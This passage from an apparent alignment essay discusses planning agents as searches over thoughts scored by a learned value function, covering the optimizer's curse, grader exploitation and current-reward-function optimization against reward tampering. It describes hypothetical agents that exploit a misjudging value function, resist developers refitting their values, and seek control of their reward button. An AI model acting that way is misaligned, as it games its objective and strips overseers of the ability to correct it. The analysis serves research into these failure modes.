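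### Planning as input search

The step-by-step decision closely resembles activation maximization. The agent varies a thought instead of an image, holds its world model and values almost fixed while it deliberates, and keeps whichever thought scores higher.

| | Activation maximization | Trained policy | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The picture or prompt | The policy's weights | The thought |
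| When the search happens | While making each input | During training | At every decision |
| What limits the candidates | Any prior the researchers add | The starting model and any KL penalty | What the world model considers possible |

This makes rare exploits easier to reach. Suppose each independent thought has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the moss plan. An agent that considers 100 thoughts has about a 1% chance of finding the plan, but one that considers 10,000 has a 63% chance. In the earlier example, a policy that wrote about moss once in 10,000 descriptions needed about 33,400 updates before it did so half the time. Thoughts and updates are different units, but the planner acts on the moss plan the first time it thinks of it, while the policy has to earn reward for moss many times.

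Agents also direct their search for plans. In Byrnes's account, someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the ending "and then the coconut is open" in mind and looks for beginnings that lead to it. The search continues because the appealing ending adds value to every thought along the way. An agent could therefore start from whatever most strongly activates its tree concept and work backward to a plan.

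The same mechanism discourages the agent from checking its plans. A thought that ends "and then it turns out there are no trees" has a low value, so the agent tends to drop it. Byrnes recommends that people counter this by learning to value looking for flaws in their plans. Developers could try to give an agent the same habit, though the value it places on checking would be another readout that could be wrong.

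In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Turner and Garrett Baker apply the inference about maximized inputs to planning. They imagine an agent whose values respond to the activation of its concept of a diamond. If it searched every possible plan, it would choose the one that activates the concept most strongly, which probably wouldn't make many diamonds. Their argument relies on the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest-rated option to be overrated. If all the plans are equally good and the rating errors are independent and normally distributed, the top-rated plan's error averages about 0.85 standard deviations with three plans and 3.9 with 10,000.

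The evidence from frozen networks therefore applies more directly to this agent than to a trained policy. The closest match is Nguyen and colleagues' search through an image generator's codes. A world model restricts an agent to thoughts that make sense to it, much as the generator restricted their search to realistic pictures. That search produced both convincing candles and the branches without birds. Byrnes's agent is only a proposal, so we don't know how often its plans would score highly but lack the intended concept, as the branches did.

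### How much a realistic world model rules out

One reply is that a planner can't think every possible thought. Byrnes points out that a person sitting at a desk in Boston can't think that they are scuba-diving off Madagascar, and that nobody can picture an octagon that is both still and spinning. A coherent plan would rarely include anything like the coloured static that excited the bell pepper unit.

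This protects against nonsense but not against a coherent plan that the value function misjudges. The agent can understand that a plot covered with moss and paint has no trunks or branches, and its tree concept may still respond strongly. A world model is also a weaker limit than a KL penalty in one respect. A KL penalty is larger for rarer outputs, while a world model excludes only what it predicts can't happen, so the agent may adopt a plan that nobody has ever tried. One side in the exchange about faces wanted this freedom, but it also allows strange plans whose only merit is a high score.

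The world model can also be wrong. If it overestimates how many oaks will survive on a rocky slope, the search will tend to favour that slope. An input search on a frozen network has no equivalent error, because the network scores the actual picture rather than a forecast.

Turner and Baker place more weight on how hard the agent searches. A person choosing between three research projects may pick a slightly worse one because of a bad mood, but probably won't make a catastrophic mistake. When a commenter said that useful AI would need the benefits of planning, Turner agreed that developers need not avoid planning. Turner objected to an agent that cares about a grader's output instead of diamonds. Turner and Baker compare a child who wants to work hard with one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. Only the second child has a reason to look for ways to mislead her.

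Byrnes replied that the conflict remains but has moved out of view. An agent that values diamonds directly values them as it understands them, which may differ from what its developers meant. If so, the developers may see an exploit where the agent sees a clever way to make diamonds. Byrnes thinks the real problem is with simple scores that never improve and are applied to an enormous range of plans.

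### Judging a plan by present values

Byrnes also argues that a planner that values thoughts about trees can reject a plan to alter its own mind so that everything looks like a tree, because it judges the plan by its present values. In his example, the moon enthusiast learns that a villain is about to blow up the moon. The enthusiast could tape a white paper circle to the ceiling and somehow come to believe that it is the moon. But the plan is itself a thought, in which the moon is gone and there is some paper on the ceiling. The enthusiast rejects it because that thought scores badly by present values.

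*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) formalizes this principle as current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores it with its current reward function. Suppose a plan would destroy all the trees and install a new reward function that gives 100 points for bare ground. The current function gives bare ground 0 points, so the agent chooses to plant oaks instead, which scores 0.6.

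This is a strong reply to worries about deliberate self-deception, and it removes one motive for causing readout drift. It doesn't help with the moss, because the present value function already scores moss and paint at 0.9, and the agent can choose them without deceiving itself. A commenter on Byrnes's plan made a similar point about the moon. If someone's only idea of the moon is a white circle overhead, a paper circle satisfies it, and for them caring about the moon means protecting the paper.

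An agent that judges plans by its present values can make such an error harder to correct. Developers who notice the moss could try to refit the value function with better examples, much as Libon and colleagues refitted their probes during training. But an agent that understood this plan would predict that it leads to fewer plots of moss and paint, so it would score the plan low. *Reward is not the optimization target* includes a related remark by Quintin Pope, who expects an AI to want control of its reward button, if only to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse.
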